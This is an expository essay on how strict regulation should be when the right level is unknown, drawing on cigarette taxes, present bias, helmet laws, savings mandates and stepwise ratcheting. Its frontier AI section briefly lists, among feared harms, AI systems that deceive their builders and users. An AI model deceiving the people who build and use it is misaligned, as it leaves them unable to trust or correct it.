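# Raising safety requirements step by step when the right level is unknown

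## How strict a rule should be, as a separate question from whether to have one

A government that regulates something must decide whether to have a rule and how strict to make it. A good argument for having a rule usually doesn't show how strict it should be. In his 2014 essay *From Helmets to Savings and Inheritance Taxes*, Saul Levmore, a law professor at the University of Chicago, observed that one can be confident that government should act to clean the air or defend the country, yet have no confidence about how much it should do.

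Smoking is a familiar case. In a companion article, *Internality Regulation Through Public Choice* (2014), Levmore described how governments that had once subsidised tobacco moved to warnings, higher taxes, advertising limits and minimum ages. As suspicions about second-hand smoke grew, they widened no-smoking zones and allowed or even started lawsuits against manufacturers. Such regulation has an obvious appeal, but Levmore thought it was hard to determine how strict it should be, because people react differently to smoke and because taxes and bans burden them unequally.

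One response is to start with a mild rule, tighten it in steps and watch what happens. Whether that is sensible depends on how bad it would be to set the wrong level, and on why the right level is unknown.

### What strictness means

The strictness of a rule, or its stringency, is how much the rule demands, and its unit depends on the policy tool. The strictness of a tax, such as one on cigarettes, is its rate. A larger subsidy gives a stronger incentive. A mandate, such as a requirement to wear a helmet or keep a factory's emissions under a limit, becomes stricter as its standard rises. Bans vary in scope. A ban on cigarette advertising, for example, may cover only television or every medium.

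Comparing the strictness of such different tools requires a common measure. The OECD briefing *How Stringent Are Environmental Policies?* defines stringency as the explicit or implicit cost that a policy puts on harmful behaviour such as pollution. A carbon tax imposes an explicit cost, while an emission limit imposes an implicit one because the factory must spend money to comply. The OECD's index based on this definition combines 13 policy instruments, including carbon taxes, emission standards and public spending on low-carbon research, across 40 countries from 1990 to 2020. Every country in the index tightened its policies between 2000 and 2020, and France, Switzerland, Luxembourg and Finland were among the strictest by the end. The index does not show whether Finland is too strict or its neighbours too lax, because that depends on what the extra strictness is worth.

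A rule's optimal stringency is the level at which making it slightly stricter would cost society as much as it gains. Below that level, tightening the rule does more good than harm, and above it, loosening the rule would be an improvement. The gains often come from reducing an externality, which is a cost that a choice imposes on other people, such as the smoke a smoker's neighbour breathes. (Some rules aim instead at costs that people impose on their own future selves, which economists call internalities.) Levmore notes that governments set speed limits with other people in mind, as in school zones. Hardly anyone disputes that there should be a limit outside a school, but a town can still disagree about what it should be.

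American federal agencies have to consider how strict a rule should be as a separate question. Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the budget office's guidance on weighing the costs and benefits of rules, an agency should generally analyse a stricter and a looser alternative alongside the option it prefers. The Biden administration replaced that version in November 2023, but in January 2025 the White House's executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) directed the budget office to bring it back. Comparing three levels is good practice, but it only helps an agency that can estimate each level's effects.

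### What it costs not to know

A small example puts numbers on the problem. Let *s* be the strictness of a rule, and suppose that its net benefit to society is

b·s − s²/2

The first term is the gain, which rises by *b* for each unit of strictness. The second term is the cost, which grows faster than strictness because people take the cheap precautions first. At strictness *s*, tightening the rule slightly adds *b* per unit to the gain and *s* per unit to the cost. The best level is therefore *s* = *b*, where the two are equal and the net benefit is b²/2.

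Now suppose that the regulator does not know *b*, which is equally likely to be 2 or 8. Either way *b* is positive, so a mild enough rule is certain to be better than no rule. The regulator can therefore be sure that it should regulate, even though the right level of strictness differs by a factor of four depending on *b*.

If the regulator must choose once and for all, the choice with the highest average result is 5, the average of 2 and 8. If *b* turns out to be 8, the rule yields 27.5 out of a possible 32. If *b* turns out to be 2, it yields −2.5, and society would have been better off without the rule. The table also gives the results for other choices.

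| Strictness | Net benefit if b = 2 | Net benefit if b = 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no rule) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 14 | 8 |
| 4 | 0 | 24 | 12 |
| 5 | −2.5 | 27.5 | 12.5 |
| 8 | −16 | 32 | 8 |
| Equal to b, if the regulator knows it | 2 | 32 | 17 |

A regulator who knew *b* in advance would choose 2 or 8 accordingly and get 17 on average. Without that knowledge, the best a regulator can do is 12.5. The difference, 4.5, is the value of knowing the right level and the most anyone should pay to find out.

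Missing the optimum in either direction reduces net benefit by half the square of the distance. A miss of three units loses 4.5 and a miss of one unit loses only 0.5, so even rough learning that narrows the error from three units to one gives a regulator most of what perfect knowledge would bring. The net benefit falls to zero at exactly twice the optimum, and any rule stricter than that is worse than none. In the example, 4 is therefore the strictest rule that cannot do net harm in either case. A cautious regulator might well accept an average net benefit of 12 instead of 12.5 for that assurance.

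The arithmetic assumes that a rule three units too strict is as bad as one three units too lax. This is often untrue of real rules. If the harm is irreversible, being too lax is worse. If officials cannot loosen the rule once they have tightened it, being too strict is worse, because society continues to bear the burden of the mistake.

### Why the right level is hidden

The regulator could ask the people affected by the rule what *b* is. Many of them know something useful, but they also have a stake in the answer. A factory that must pay to comply gains if the regulator believes that *b* is 2, and its neighbours gain if the regulator believes that it is 8. If each side gives the same report whatever the truth, the regulator learns nothing from them and still considers 2 and 8 equally likely.

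Political support is also a poor guide to how strict a rule should be. Levmore points out that nonsmokers will tend to back a cigarette tax because it falls on smokers and the revenue benefits many. Their support for a higher rate is therefore weak evidence that the higher rate is right. Levmore adds that the level a coalition arrives at depends on who can organise, and need not be the best one for society. Paying people to tell the truth can make matters worse. If the government rewarded smokers for quitting, some would falsely claim to have quit, and some nonsmokers would claim to have smoked.

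Economists' standard remedy for externalities is the Pigouvian tax, which equals the harm that an activity does to others. Part of its attraction is that the regulator needs to know only the harm, because each person who faces the tax can work out whether the activity is still worth it. But the remedy has limits when the harm is uncertain. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, modelled the release of AI algorithms whose harm to society is uncertain, by developers who disagree about the risks. They found that Pigouvian taxes fall short of the best outcome because the regulator cannot observe what each developer expects. A tax on eventual harm does little to deter a developer who expects none, but strongly deters one who expects a great deal.

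Differences between people can cause the same loss as not knowing the right level. Suppose that *b* is known to be 2 for half the population and 8 for the other half. A single rule of 5 for everybody again loses 4.5 per person on average compared with the ideal, but more study cannot recover this loss because *b* is already known. Only separate rules for each group could, and people tend to get around such rules. Levmore's example is a cigarette tax limited to young buyers, which fails because older people can buy cigarettes and pass them on. Disappointing results from a rule may therefore mean that the regulator chose the wrong level, or that no single level fits the population.

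Finally, the harm may lie in the future. Long before they know whether they will fall ill, smokers can wish that someone had discouraged them. Levmore also notes that causation is hard to prove in court when an injury builds up over many years from the behaviour of many people. A regulator who wants to estimate *b* from injuries has the same trouble, and much of the damage has happened by the time the evidence is good. With a new technology there may be no injuries to count. In *The Dos and Don'ts of Regulating AI*, from Kellogg Insight at Northwestern University's business school, Sergio Rebelo explains that the model of AI release leaves out the particular social effects of any algorithm because they are too uncertain to anticipate in realistic detail. "We don't really know what our algorithms might bring," he says.

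### Two meanings of "ratchet"

If the regulator cannot find *b* by asking or by waiting, it can still set a modest level, observe the results, and then raise it. This is often called ratcheting, after the toothed wheel that turns in only one direction. The word also has a second use, and the two uses lead to opposite opinions of the practice.

In its friendlier sense, a ratchet is deliberate tightening in steps, and "stepwise tightening" is a clearer name for it. The best-known example is the Paris Agreement on climate change. According to *The Paris Agreement*, from the UNFCCC (the United Nations climate convention under which countries made the agreement), countries work on a five-year cycle of "ratcheting up", in which each new national plan should be more ambitious than the one before. These steps serve a distant goal more than they serve learning, but in both cases nobody has to accept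 the final level of strictness at the start.

The less friendly sense is a one-way ratchet, a process that can tighten a rule but in practice cannot loosen it. Mark Lee, a law professor at the University of San Diego, describes such a process in *The Regulatory Ratchet* (2019), arguing that regulation "almost always begets more regulation". In Lee's account, a rule has unwelcome side effects, people demand a remedy, and the remedy is another rule because few organised groups support repeal. Lee's examples are a handful of episodes from American health care that fit the pattern, so they show that such a process can happen but not how common it is.

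A policy can be a one-way ratchet without anyone planning it, as in Lee's story, where nobody intends the final result. A policy that is planned to tighten in steps can also slip backwards. *The Paris Agreement* lets each country choose how to measure its own progress, and *Self-defined progression and the limits of the Paris ratchet* argues that a country can use this freedom to relax the absolute limit on its emissions from one plan to the next while still satisfying the text. India, one of the paper's cases, meets the formal requirement because its plan for 2035 raises all three of its numerical targets above those for 2030. But a target for emissions per unit of economic output can become stricter and still allow more emissions in total if output grows fast enough.

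In the worked example, a regulator that raises the requirement from 1 to 2 to 3 and can lower it again bears the loss from an overshoot only until it notices. If the regulator can only raise the requirement and finds at 5 that *b* was 2, it is stuck with −2.5.

### The same puzzle in frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) put the cost of producing one at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and counted five to ten US firms that make them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. DeepSeek is a Chinese counterpart. The feared harms include large cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and systems that deceive the people who build and use them. Ball and Ramakrishnan see considerable uncertainty and disagreement about how to measure these risks, when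 they will arise and what to do about them.

Regulators of frontier AI face the same puzzle without most of the usual sources of information. Developers know more than regulators and have a stake in the outcome, and there is no record from which to estimate the worst harms. Ball and Ramakrishnan separate the two questions much as Levmore does. They argue that rules should apply to the large companies at the frontier, and that this structure is compatible with requirements "from less to more stringent", but they do not choose among these. They say that, for now, the rules should above all reduce the uncertainty. In the example, *b* stays fixed while the regulator looks for it, but frontier models change quickly, and a requirement that suits one generation may suit the next one badly.

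## The self-control argument for regulation and the figure it leaves out

Cigarette taxes, helmet laws and compulsory saving can protect people from their own choices. Economists often defend such rules by arguing that people give the present too much weight and later regret it. This makes a good case for some tax on cigarettes. The right size of the tax depends on how much people overweight the present, which economists have found hard to measure.

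### Present bias and the tax that corrects it

Most people care somewhat less about next year than about this year. If they discount every further year at the same rate, they can make a plan and keep to it, because the passage of time does not change how one future date compares with another. A person with present bias also gives extra weight to whatever is happening now, over all later dates alike. Immordino, Menichini and Romano (2016), in *Taxing and Regulating Vices*, use a standard formula for this, in which the value of a course of action, seen from today, is

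u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is today's satisfaction, u₁ is the next period's, and so on. The factor δ is ordinary discounting, which compounds each period, while β applies only once, to all future periods. A person with β = 1 has no present bias, and the bias grows as β falls.

Suppose a smoker has β = 0.7, with δ set to 1 for simplicity. A pack costs 8 dollars, gives pleasure worth 16 dollars and does 10 dollars of harm to the smoker's later health, so the smoker would be 2 dollars better off without it. On Sunday, the price, pleasure and harm of Monday's pack all lie in the future. β shrinks them equally, so the total is still negative and the smoker resolves not to buy. On Monday, the price and pleasure are immediate, so β shrinks only the harm, to 7 dollars. The smoker now sees a gain of 1 dollar and buys the pack.

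The smoker has ignored 3 of the 10 dollars of harm. A tax of 3 dollars a pack makes up for them, and on Monday the pack then looks like the bad bargain it is. In general,

corrective tax = (1 − β) × harm

This is a Pigouvian tax with the smoker's future self in place of the neighbour. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2005), in *Optimal taxes for sin goods*, describe the health damage as a harm that people impose on their later selves. But to set the rate, the regulator must now know β as well as the size of the harm.

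Even those two numbers may not be enough to set the rate. O'Donoghue and Rabin treat the price of a good as a future cost, since money spent today means buying less of something else later. A biased buyer then underweights the price and the tax as well as the harm, and the corrective tax becomes ((1 − β)/β) × (price + harm). For the smoker above, the tax is 7.71 dollars instead of 3. O'Donoghue and Rabin say that their conclusions do not depend on this choice. The case for a tax does hold either way, but the rate more than doubles.

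### One tax for people with different biases

Experiments on how people trade sooner rewards against later ones leave a wide range for β. Gruber and Kőszegi, in *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (2001), inferred a β of at least 0.7 from weekly discount rates of 10 to 30 percent, and noted that the economist David Laibson had used 0.6. They thought most of the evidence pointed to a figure above 0.5, and chose 0.9 for their own calculations to assume only a modest bias. For 10 dollars of harm, the tax is 5 dollars if β is 0.5 and 1 dollar if β is 0.9.

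Some smokers may have no present bias. They weigh the harm to themselves in full and enjoy smoking enough to accept it, so the right tax for them is zero, leaving aside any harm to others. Shopkeepers cannot tell them from other smokers, so everybody pays the same rate.

Suppose that half of all smokers have a β of 0.7 and the other half have no bias. If the value that people place on a pack varies evenly across the population, the loss from a wrong tax grows with the square of the error, as in the example with *b*. The right tax is 3 dollars for the biased half and zero for the others. A tax of 1.50 dollars is too low for the first group and too high for the second by the same amount, and it cuts the total loss in half compared with no tax. A tax of 3 dollars is right for the biased half but 3 dollars too high for the others, so the total loss is as large as with no tax. The regulator may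 also be wrong about β. If the biased half really have a β of 0.9, the tax of 1.50 dollars causes two and a half times as much loss as no tax.

Small taxes are much safer. If the tax is 10 cents, the unbiased smokers who stop buying because of it lose at most 10 cents a pack, since the pack was barely worth its full cost to them. Biased smokers who stop had been buying packs that left them almost 3 dollars worse off. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that, because of this difference, some positive tax beats no tax whatever the mix of tastes and biases. In illustrative calculations where the health cost is twice the price, they find that the best tax is 14.9 percent of the price if half of the buyers have a β of 0.9, 5.6 percent if only a fifth do, and 1.5 percent if half have a β of 0.99.

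If the government shares out the revenue equally, people without self-control problems may even gain from the tax, because they buy less and so get back more than they pay. People with self-control problems pay more than they get back, and they may lose more money than their better choices are worth. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's example, a tax can leave both groups better off on average as long as β is larger than the share of people who have no bias.

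In the example with two kinds of smoker, the best single rate is the average of 3 dollars and zero, but the best rate is not always the average. Haavio and Kotakorpi (2007), in *The Political Economy of Sin Taxes*, found that under mild conditions it is higher than the average distortion that self-control problems cause. The rate should reflect the average distortion among people whose purchases the tax changes, so it should be higher if the most biased people change their purchases the most. To set the rate well, a regulator therefore needs to know how bias varies across the population and how strongly each kind of buyer responds to price.

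### From regret to a mistake

The argument behind the formula has four premises: people regret their choices, the regret shows that they made a mistake, the state can correct the mistake, and the state knows how large the correction should be.

Few people would deny that many smokers regret smoking, but it is less clear that their regret shows a mistake. Gruber and Kőszegi point to smokers who say they want to quit but cannot, and who look for devices that would force them to. In an influential 1988 model, the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy described a "rational addict", who knows that smoking today will make it harder to stop, takes all the future consequences into account and smokes anyway because the pleasure is worth it. Such a person may well be sorry after falling ill without having made a mistake, just as someone may be sorry to have lost a fair bet.

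Gruber and Kőszegi tried to learn whether smokers are rational addicts or have present bias. They collected the dates on which American states passed cigarette tax increases and the dates on which these took effect. In the months between, sales rose as people stocked up, but women who gave birth in those months reported smoking less. Smokers evidently look ahead, but rational addicts and smokers with present bias both do so, and the data were too imprecise to tell them apart. Gruber and Kőszegi concede that they have not proved that smokers' preferences are inconsistent over time, and rely instead on laboratory work, which finds such inconsistency almost everywhere. If smokers are rational addicts, as Becker and Murphy argue, the tax for the smoker's own sake should be zero.

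A smoker may want to abstain on Sunday but want a cigarette on Monday, and the formula uses Sunday's preference. Glaeser (2005), in *Paternalism and Psychology*, objects that such a policy always trades a person's welfare at one time against that person's welfare at another. Gruber and Kőszegi partly answer this objection with a model in which a small tax benefits all of a smoker's successive selves, since each gives up very little and gains from the restraint of later selves. Larger taxes put the selves' interests in conflict. The best rate is lower if the self present when the tax is introduced decides, though Gruber and Kőszegi think the difference is usually modest.

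### Whether the state can do better

Glaeser thinks the best response to weak self-control is to make it easier for smokers to solve the problem privately. Gruber and Kőszegi doubt that markets will solve it. If one firm sold an injection that made smoking painful, another would have a reason to sell the antidote. Private contracts would work little better because a court cannot easily verify whether somebody has smoked, but a tax avoids both problems.

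Officials make mistakes too. Glaeser argues that people make fewer errors when they have more to lose. Consumers suffer the consequences of their own bad choices, while officials suffer very little when they choose badly for strangers. A company that wants to spread a false belief will also find it cheaper to persuade a handful of officials than millions of customers. Glaeser calls his models "far from definitive" and accepts that governments sometimes choose better.

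Glaeser's argument about incentives is weaker when the problem is present bias than when it is ignorance, his main subject. The smoker in the example knows the exact harm and buys the pack anyway, so a stronger incentive to learn the truth wouldn't change the decision. An official who sets next year's tax feels no craving for today's cigarette. But the official still has to find the right rate, and Glaeser's doubts about incentives still apply to that task.

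Viscusi and Gayer, in *Behavioral Public Choice*, add that officials share the biases they hope to correct and also answer to voters who have them. They cite a survey finding that 95.5 percent of behavioural economics articles proposing paternalistic policies contain no analysis of the policymakers' own abilities. Their leading example is energy efficiency. Shoppers often pass over efficient appliances whose energy savings would soon repay the higher price, and American agencies have justified strict efficiency standards largely on the ground that these shoppers are irrational. In earlier work, Viscusi and Gayer found that pollution and the other traditional reasons for regulating added little to the case, so if the agencies have misjudged the shoppers, not much else supports the rules. They conclude that fallible consumers should be compared with fallible officials, not that every such rule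 is mistaken.

### How large a tax the evidence supports

Gruber and Kőszegi made the best-known attempt to estimate how high the cigarette tax should be. They began with the harm to the smoker, taking a value of $6.4 million for a life from existing research and converting it into $99,110 for a year at the end of a smoker's life. Smokers die 6.1 years early on average, so the loss, spread over all the packs they smoke, comes to $30.45 a pack, about a hundred times the usual estimates of the harm to other people.

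With a β of 0.9, the formula (1 − β) × harm gives a tax of about 3 dollars. Gruber and Kőszegi report lower rates, between 0.33 and 2.89 dollars, because they assume smokers who know about their own weakness. Such smokers already smoke less today to help restrain themselves tomorrow, so a smaller tax is enough. The exact rate depends on how strongly past smoking drives present smoking and how quickly its effect fades. Gruber and Kőszegi could not measure either directly, but smoking settled at a new level fairly quickly after actual tax rises, which ruled out the lowest rates. They concluded that the tax should be at least about a dollar a pack. At the time, federal and state taxes together averaged 65 cents.

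The one-dollar tax is a minimum under particular assumptions. It leaves out all the harm smokers suffer before they die, and it assumes a mild bias. With the same harm, the simple formula gives about 9 dollars for a β of 0.7 and about 15 dollars for a β of 0.5. Smokers who do not foresee their self-control problems would need a higher tax than those who do, but Gruber and Kőszegi did not try to calculate it because they would have had to guess how badly such smokers misjudge themselves. The tax also falls towards zero as the share of rational addicts grows. A regulator could therefore accept the whole argument and still not know whether to double the tax or multiply it by ten.

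In *A Theory of Government Regulation of Addictive Bads* (2002), Gruber and Kőszegi argue that poorer smokers respond much more to price and so benefit more from the help with self-control that a tax provides. This is their reply to the common complaint that such taxes fall hardest on the poor. For most of the values they tried, the poor gained relative to the rich. The conclusion again depends on a positive bias, because a tax gives a rational addict no such help.

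Later economists have tried to measure the bias instead of assuming it. In *Regressive Sin Taxes, With an Application to the Optimal Soda Tax*, Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky combined records of what American households bought with a survey of their nutrition knowledge and self-control. They estimated that the best federal tax on sugary drinks is 1 to 2.1 cents per ounce. The best tax for a single city could be as much as 60 percent lower, because people can shop outside it. The top of the federal range is about twice the bottom, which is much more precise than the guesses for cigarettes, but the estimate depends on the survey answers being a fair guide to people's mistakes.

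### The knowledge objection

The most sustained attack on this programme comes from the economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman. In *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2009), they criticise policies that promise to help people by their own standards. Supporters of these policies use people's "true" preferences as the standard. Rizzo and Whitman describe these as the preferences people would have with perfect knowledge, unlimited mental ability and no lack of willpower. Nobody has ever chosen under those conditions, so a regulator cannot observe these preferences directly.

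The objection borrows from Friedrich Hayek, who argued that central planners fail because they cannot gather the knowledge that millions of buyers and sellers hold. Rizzo and Whitman grant that a fully informed regulator could in principle improve people's lives, but they argue that a regulator without that information has no reason to expect an improvement and will often make things worse. A Reason magazine review of their 2020 book *Escaping Paternalism* gives the example of a tax on fatty food. Some people overeat because of a bias, some already control themselves, and some value their favourite dishes above a longer life. Regulators routinely lack information on who belongs to which group and how large the biases are, so a single tax can easily do more harm than good.

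Rizzo and Whitman are right about much of this. In the example with two kinds of smoker, a tax of the wrong size could be worse than none, and the right size depends on exactly the facts they list. Their objection is weaker against the claim that some tax is justified. A regulator who is sure that a fair number of smokers underweight the harm can expect a gain from a very small tax without knowing smokers' true preferences in detail. The knowledge problem therefore mainly affects how strict to be. It also affects whether to regulate at all if the regulator cannot even tell that the bias exists or cannot keep the tax small.

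Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who helped found the movement that Rizzo and Whitman criticise, has argued that behavioural research either can now overcome the lack of knowledge or plausibly could. Rizzo and Whitman disagree in *The Unsolved Hayekian Knowledge Problem in Behavioral Economics*. The soda study is probably the kind of evidence that would help Sunstein most, because it measures self-control across households. But the argument for regulation still assumes that the state knows the harm. Cremer and colleagues make this assumption explicit in their own work on such taxes, where the government is assumed to perceive the damage to health correctly.

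Another reply is to let people reveal their preferences before temptation arrives. O'Donoghue and Rabin propose "sin licences". The state sets a high tax on, say, potato chips, and sells a licence for one cent that lets the holder buy them tax-free later. People who really want to eat chips buy the licence. People who know on Sunday that they would be better off without chips do not buy it, and on Monday the tax keeps them to their plan. The regulator does not have to find out who is biased or know β exactly, because any tax high enough to deter the most biased buyer is sufficient.

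The scheme works this neatly only if people know their future tastes and everyone has had the chance to buy a licence. A visitor from out of town, or someone who left their licence at home, faces the full tax for no good reason. The more such people there are, the lower the tax should be, so the regulator again has to estimate a rate. People may also buy a licence when they are hungry, wrongly expecting to feel the same all year.

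### Mandates, nudges or neither

Sunstein (2026), in *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, sorts this debate into three camps. Coercive paternalists think evidence of human error greatly strengthens the case for mandates and bans. Libertarian paternalists prefer nudges, measures such as warnings and automatic enrolment that steer people but leave them free to choose otherwise. Antipaternalists accept at most efforts to improve people's ability to choose, such as teaching them about money or statistics.

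Sunstein is a libertarian paternalist, but he thinks mandates, nudges and leaving people alone can each be the right approach if the aim is people's welfare. The case for a mandate is stronger when all or most people make the same mistake. Nudges often have the advantage when people differ, since those who do not need the help can ignore it. When people differ, know what they are doing and have no bias, it makes a good deal of sense to leave them alone. In the smoking example, the first case corresponds to everybody having a low β, the second to a mixture, and the third to everybody having a β of 1.

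In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein describes a dispute between coercive paternalists and nudgers. Coercive paternalists, such as the philosopher Sarah Conly, argue that if people make mistakes that ruin their lives, and a ban would do more good than harm, it is timid to stop at a warning label. Nudgers answer that people who reject a nudge may have good reasons, and they judge a policy by whether it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein would still accept compulsory seat belts and social security, and thinks that nudgers might support other mandates where the evidence is very strong.

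This is a sensible guide to the choice of tool, but it assumes much of the knowledge that Rizzo and Whitman say is missing. A regulator has to know how widespread the mistake is before it can choose between a mandate and a nudge. The test of people's own judgement is also hard to apply to a smoker who judges differently on Sunday than on Monday. And a regulator that has chosen a mandate must still decide how demanding it should be.

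### Government as an agent for people who want help

Levmore starts from the people who make mistakes, whereas most defences of such taxes start from a government that spots and corrects them. A smoker who wants to quit may, in a strong moment, look for a way to keep from smoking in a weak one. One method is to give money to a friend, who returns it if the smoker abstains and otherwise gives it to someone the smoker detests. A New Zealander went further and auctioned off a promise to pay a thousand dollars for every cigarette he smoked after a certain date. These schemes work less well because a smoker can sneak a cigarette without anyone knowing.

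Government can help because it can tax cigarettes without checking who smokes them. The tax also stays in place through a second and third attempt to quit, whereas smokers must renew a private commitment each time. On this account, people use the government to control their future selves.

Levmore thinks that people who need help are sometimes in the best position to judge how strong it should be. A smoker who would vote on Sunday for a $3 tax starting on Monday has already worked out how large the tax should be, which the regulator could not. Such a vote would also give the regulator some evidence, missing when smokers never asked for the tax, that they regard their smoking as a mistake.

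Smokers who want help rarely win a vote by themselves. They are scattered, and their moments of resolve do not all fall on election day. Smokers who mean to continue are easier to identify and have the tobacco companies on their side. Those who want help therefore need allies, and Levmore finds them among nonsmokers who expect to pay for smokers' medical care. These nonsmokers may be wrong about the overall cost, because people who die early also draw less in pensions, but their belief is what matters politically.

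Many potential allies also worry about precedent. Someone who enjoys an occasional drink may fear that help for smokers will lead to higher taxes on alcohol. Levmore suggests that second-hand smoke solved this problem, because it allowed people to support smoking bans as protection for bystanders without endorsing protection from oneself in general. People who want to lose weight have no comparable argument, and fit people have little reason to support a sugar tax that they would also pay. But dieters need the government less than smokers do, because anyone can verify a person's weight, so a private contract can reward weight loss.

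Levmore admits that the theory does not predict which laws will pass. It is a way of interpreting existing laws, and other explanations would fit the examples too. The rate a coalition settles on may also be far from the one that smokers who want to quit would have chosen on Sunday.

### Helmets, smoking and savings

The amount that a regulator must know varies a great deal between helmets, smoking and savings, all of which Levmore discusses. Helmets are the easiest. The economist Thomas Schelling made ice hockey the standard example in 1973. Players would rather wear helmets if everybody did, but each goes without as long as the others do. Levmore makes the same point about motorcyclists and skiers, who may fear looking uncool or cowardly. Nobody here needs to have present bias. The obstacle is that people cannot act together, and a law removes it at once. (Levmore notes that workplace safety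 rules can similarly suit employers who want a level playing field, and AI developers who ask for limits on their whole industry may be in a similar position.)

A modest minimum is enough for helmets. Once everybody must wear a basic one, the embarrassment is gone, and anyone who wants a better helmet can buy it. The regulator does not need to estimate β or find the ideal thickness of padding, and it does not need allies, since no organised group opposes the rule. Some American states have repealed their helmet laws, which Levmore thinks fits the theory. The law made people try helmets, and if they still dislike them when embarrassment is no longer the reason, relaxing the law almost certainly makes them better off.

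Regulating smoking requires more knowledge, but less than the tax formula suggests, because many smokers share the goal of stopping entirely. A tax well above the corrective rate does little harm to smokers who quit because of it, since they no longer pay it. For them, the regulator only needs a rate that is high enough, and might find it by raising the tax and watching who quits. A tax that is too high hurts contented smokers and those who want to quit but fail. How much weight these two groups deserve depends on their size.

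Saving for retirement is the hardest case. Present bias leads people to save too little, and many would welcome help, but they need to save different amounts. A young parent with a mortgage may sensibly save 5 percent of income while a colleague without children saves 20 percent, so a rule that forces everybody to save 12 percent suits neither of them. The regulator also cannot safely set the requirement too high, as it can for a smoker who wants to stop, because too much saving leaves a person short of money now. Levmore observes that even the natural allies of regulation, who fear having to support elderly people without savings, are wary of a government that could force them to save more than social security taxes already do.

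Sunstein would expect nudges to do best where people differ in this way. A pension plan can enrol workers automatically at a moderate rate and let them change it, so that the parent and the colleague can each save at the rate they want. A worker with strong present bias can also use that freedom to stop saving altogether.

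## The argument for tightening a rule in order to learn

A regulator who cannot calculate the right tax might find it by trial. In his essay on helmets and savings, Levmore interprets the history of cigarette regulation this way. Governments raise a tax or extend a ban, watch who supports and who opposes the change, and learn from the reaction how large the benefits and costs are. If support holds and opposition stays mild, they take another step.

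Lobbying over an actual tax is harder to fake than an answer to a regulator's question, because it takes money and effort, and people tend to spend more of both when they have more to lose.

In the worked example, suppose that each side fights in proportion to what it would gain or lose from the next step. Support then stays at *b*, the gain per unit, while opposition grows with the strictness *s*. The two sides are evenly matched when *s* = *b*, which is the best level, so a regulator who kept tightening until that point would find the best level without estimating *b*.

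The argument needs five premises:

1. Some regulation is better than none.
2. Nobody knows the best level.
3. Each step produces new information.
4. The information is about welfare, meaning how much people really gain and lose.
5. A step too far costs little, or officials can undo it.

### Testing the premises on smoking

Some tax on cigarettes is very probably better than none, but this justifies only the first step. If every smoker were a rational addict, the American tax that Gruber and Kőszegi studied would already have been too high, because it was about twice the harm a pack does to other people. A government that wants to raise the tax further needs some reason to think the next step is worth trying.

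The best level is unknown, and the range of 3 to 15 dollars a pack is wide enough that learning is valuable if the steps can narrow it.

A tax rise produces information, but slowly. Levmore notes that smokers respond more to price in the long run than in the short run, so first-year sales understate the full effect. Smokers also stock up before a rise, so the drop in sales just afterwards exaggerates the fall in smoking. A government that raises the tax every year will be measuring the effect of the second rise while smokers are still responding to the first. Some steps reveal almost nothing. When New York City tried to ban large sugary drinks, customers who wanted more could have bought two smaller ones, so sales under the ban would have been a poor guide to what an effective limit would do. Economists use formal models of search to study how far apart such steps should be.

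Tightening a rule too far does little harm if the steps are small and officials can reverse them. People who keep smoking pay an excessive cigarette tax until it is lowered, and the tax may be harder to lower than a helmet law is to repeal. Levmore observes that as the number of smokers falls, it becomes easier to raise taxes and extend bans. Fewer people are left to ask for a tax cut, and some of them are the ones who value smoking most.

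### Whether lobbying measures welfare

The weakest of the five premises is that the reaction to a step measures gains and losses. Levmore's own account of interest groups gives good reasons to doubt it. Levmore writes that the most one can usually say about a contest between such groups is that "organized groups overachieve".

Suppose that *b* is 8 and that the opponents of a rule are twice as well organised as its supporters, so that a dollar of loss produces twice as much lobbying as a dollar of gain. The two sides then balance at a strictness of 4, where the net benefit is 24 instead of 32. If the supporters are twice as well organised, the sides balance at 16, which is twice the optimum. The net benefit there is zero, so society is no better off than with no rule.

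Taking more steps does not solve this problem. The regulator sees support of 8 at every level of strictness if *b* is 8 and the sides are equally organised, but also if *b* is 4 and the supporters are twice as well organised. Opposition looks the same in both cases too, so the regulator would stop at 8 either way, which is the best level in the first case and worth nothing in the second. To tell the cases apart, it needs other evidence of how well each side turns its interests into pressure.

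Opposition to a tax also reflects the money it transfers. Someone who smokes 300 packs a year and doesn't cut down loses 300 dollars a year when the tax rises by a dollar a pack, but the government gains that money. The cost to society comes from smokers giving up packs they would have been right to enjoy. Levmore gives the extreme case of a tax on waking up in the morning. Its burden might be very unfair, but it would distort nobody's behaviour, and nearly everyone would presumably still fight it.

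Smokers' lobbying may also vary with their resolve. A smoker who would welcome a higher tax on Sunday may sign a petition against it on Monday. Levmore thinks a government could get around this by publishing a plan and collecting signatures over a long period, so that people could sign when their resolve was strong and not easily withdraw later. These signatures would be better evidence of how many smokers want help than the lobbying around a single vote.

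Mild opposition can also mislead. Levmore mentions, as one explanation, that smokers accepted smoking bans because they feared an outright ban on cigarettes. In a block of flats, some owners may pretend to want fewer fire precautions so that other owners will pay for them. Levmore cannot say whether building codes are typically stricter or laxer than the median voter would like or an expert would recommend.

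People's reaction to a tighter rule is more informative after they have lived with it for a while. If bar owners fight a smoking ban and then stop asking for its repeal, they have probably found that it cost them less than they feared. But their opposition may have faded only because many smokers have quit. Stepwise tightening is therefore better at uncovering surprises, such as a cost nobody foresaw, than at showing that a rule has reached the right level.

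### A savings rule that lets each person decide

Under Levmore's proposal for retirement saving, which does not rely on lobbying, the government would require people in their early thirties to save a share of their income, and the share would rise every two years. Each person would then choose a permanent rate. With illustrative numbers, someone might have to save 4 percent from age 30, 8 percent from 32 and 12 percent from 34, and then choose a permanent rate at 36.

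Unlike a rising cigarette tax, this ratchet ends on a known date, and the person who has lived through the steps decides what comes next, so the government does not have to find one rate that suits everybody. The saver learns how it feels to live on 92 or 88 percent of income and has every reason to use that knowledge honestly. If the last step was too high, the mistake lasts two years and the money still belongs to the saver. The final choice is permanent, so the saver cannot reverse it later to spend more.

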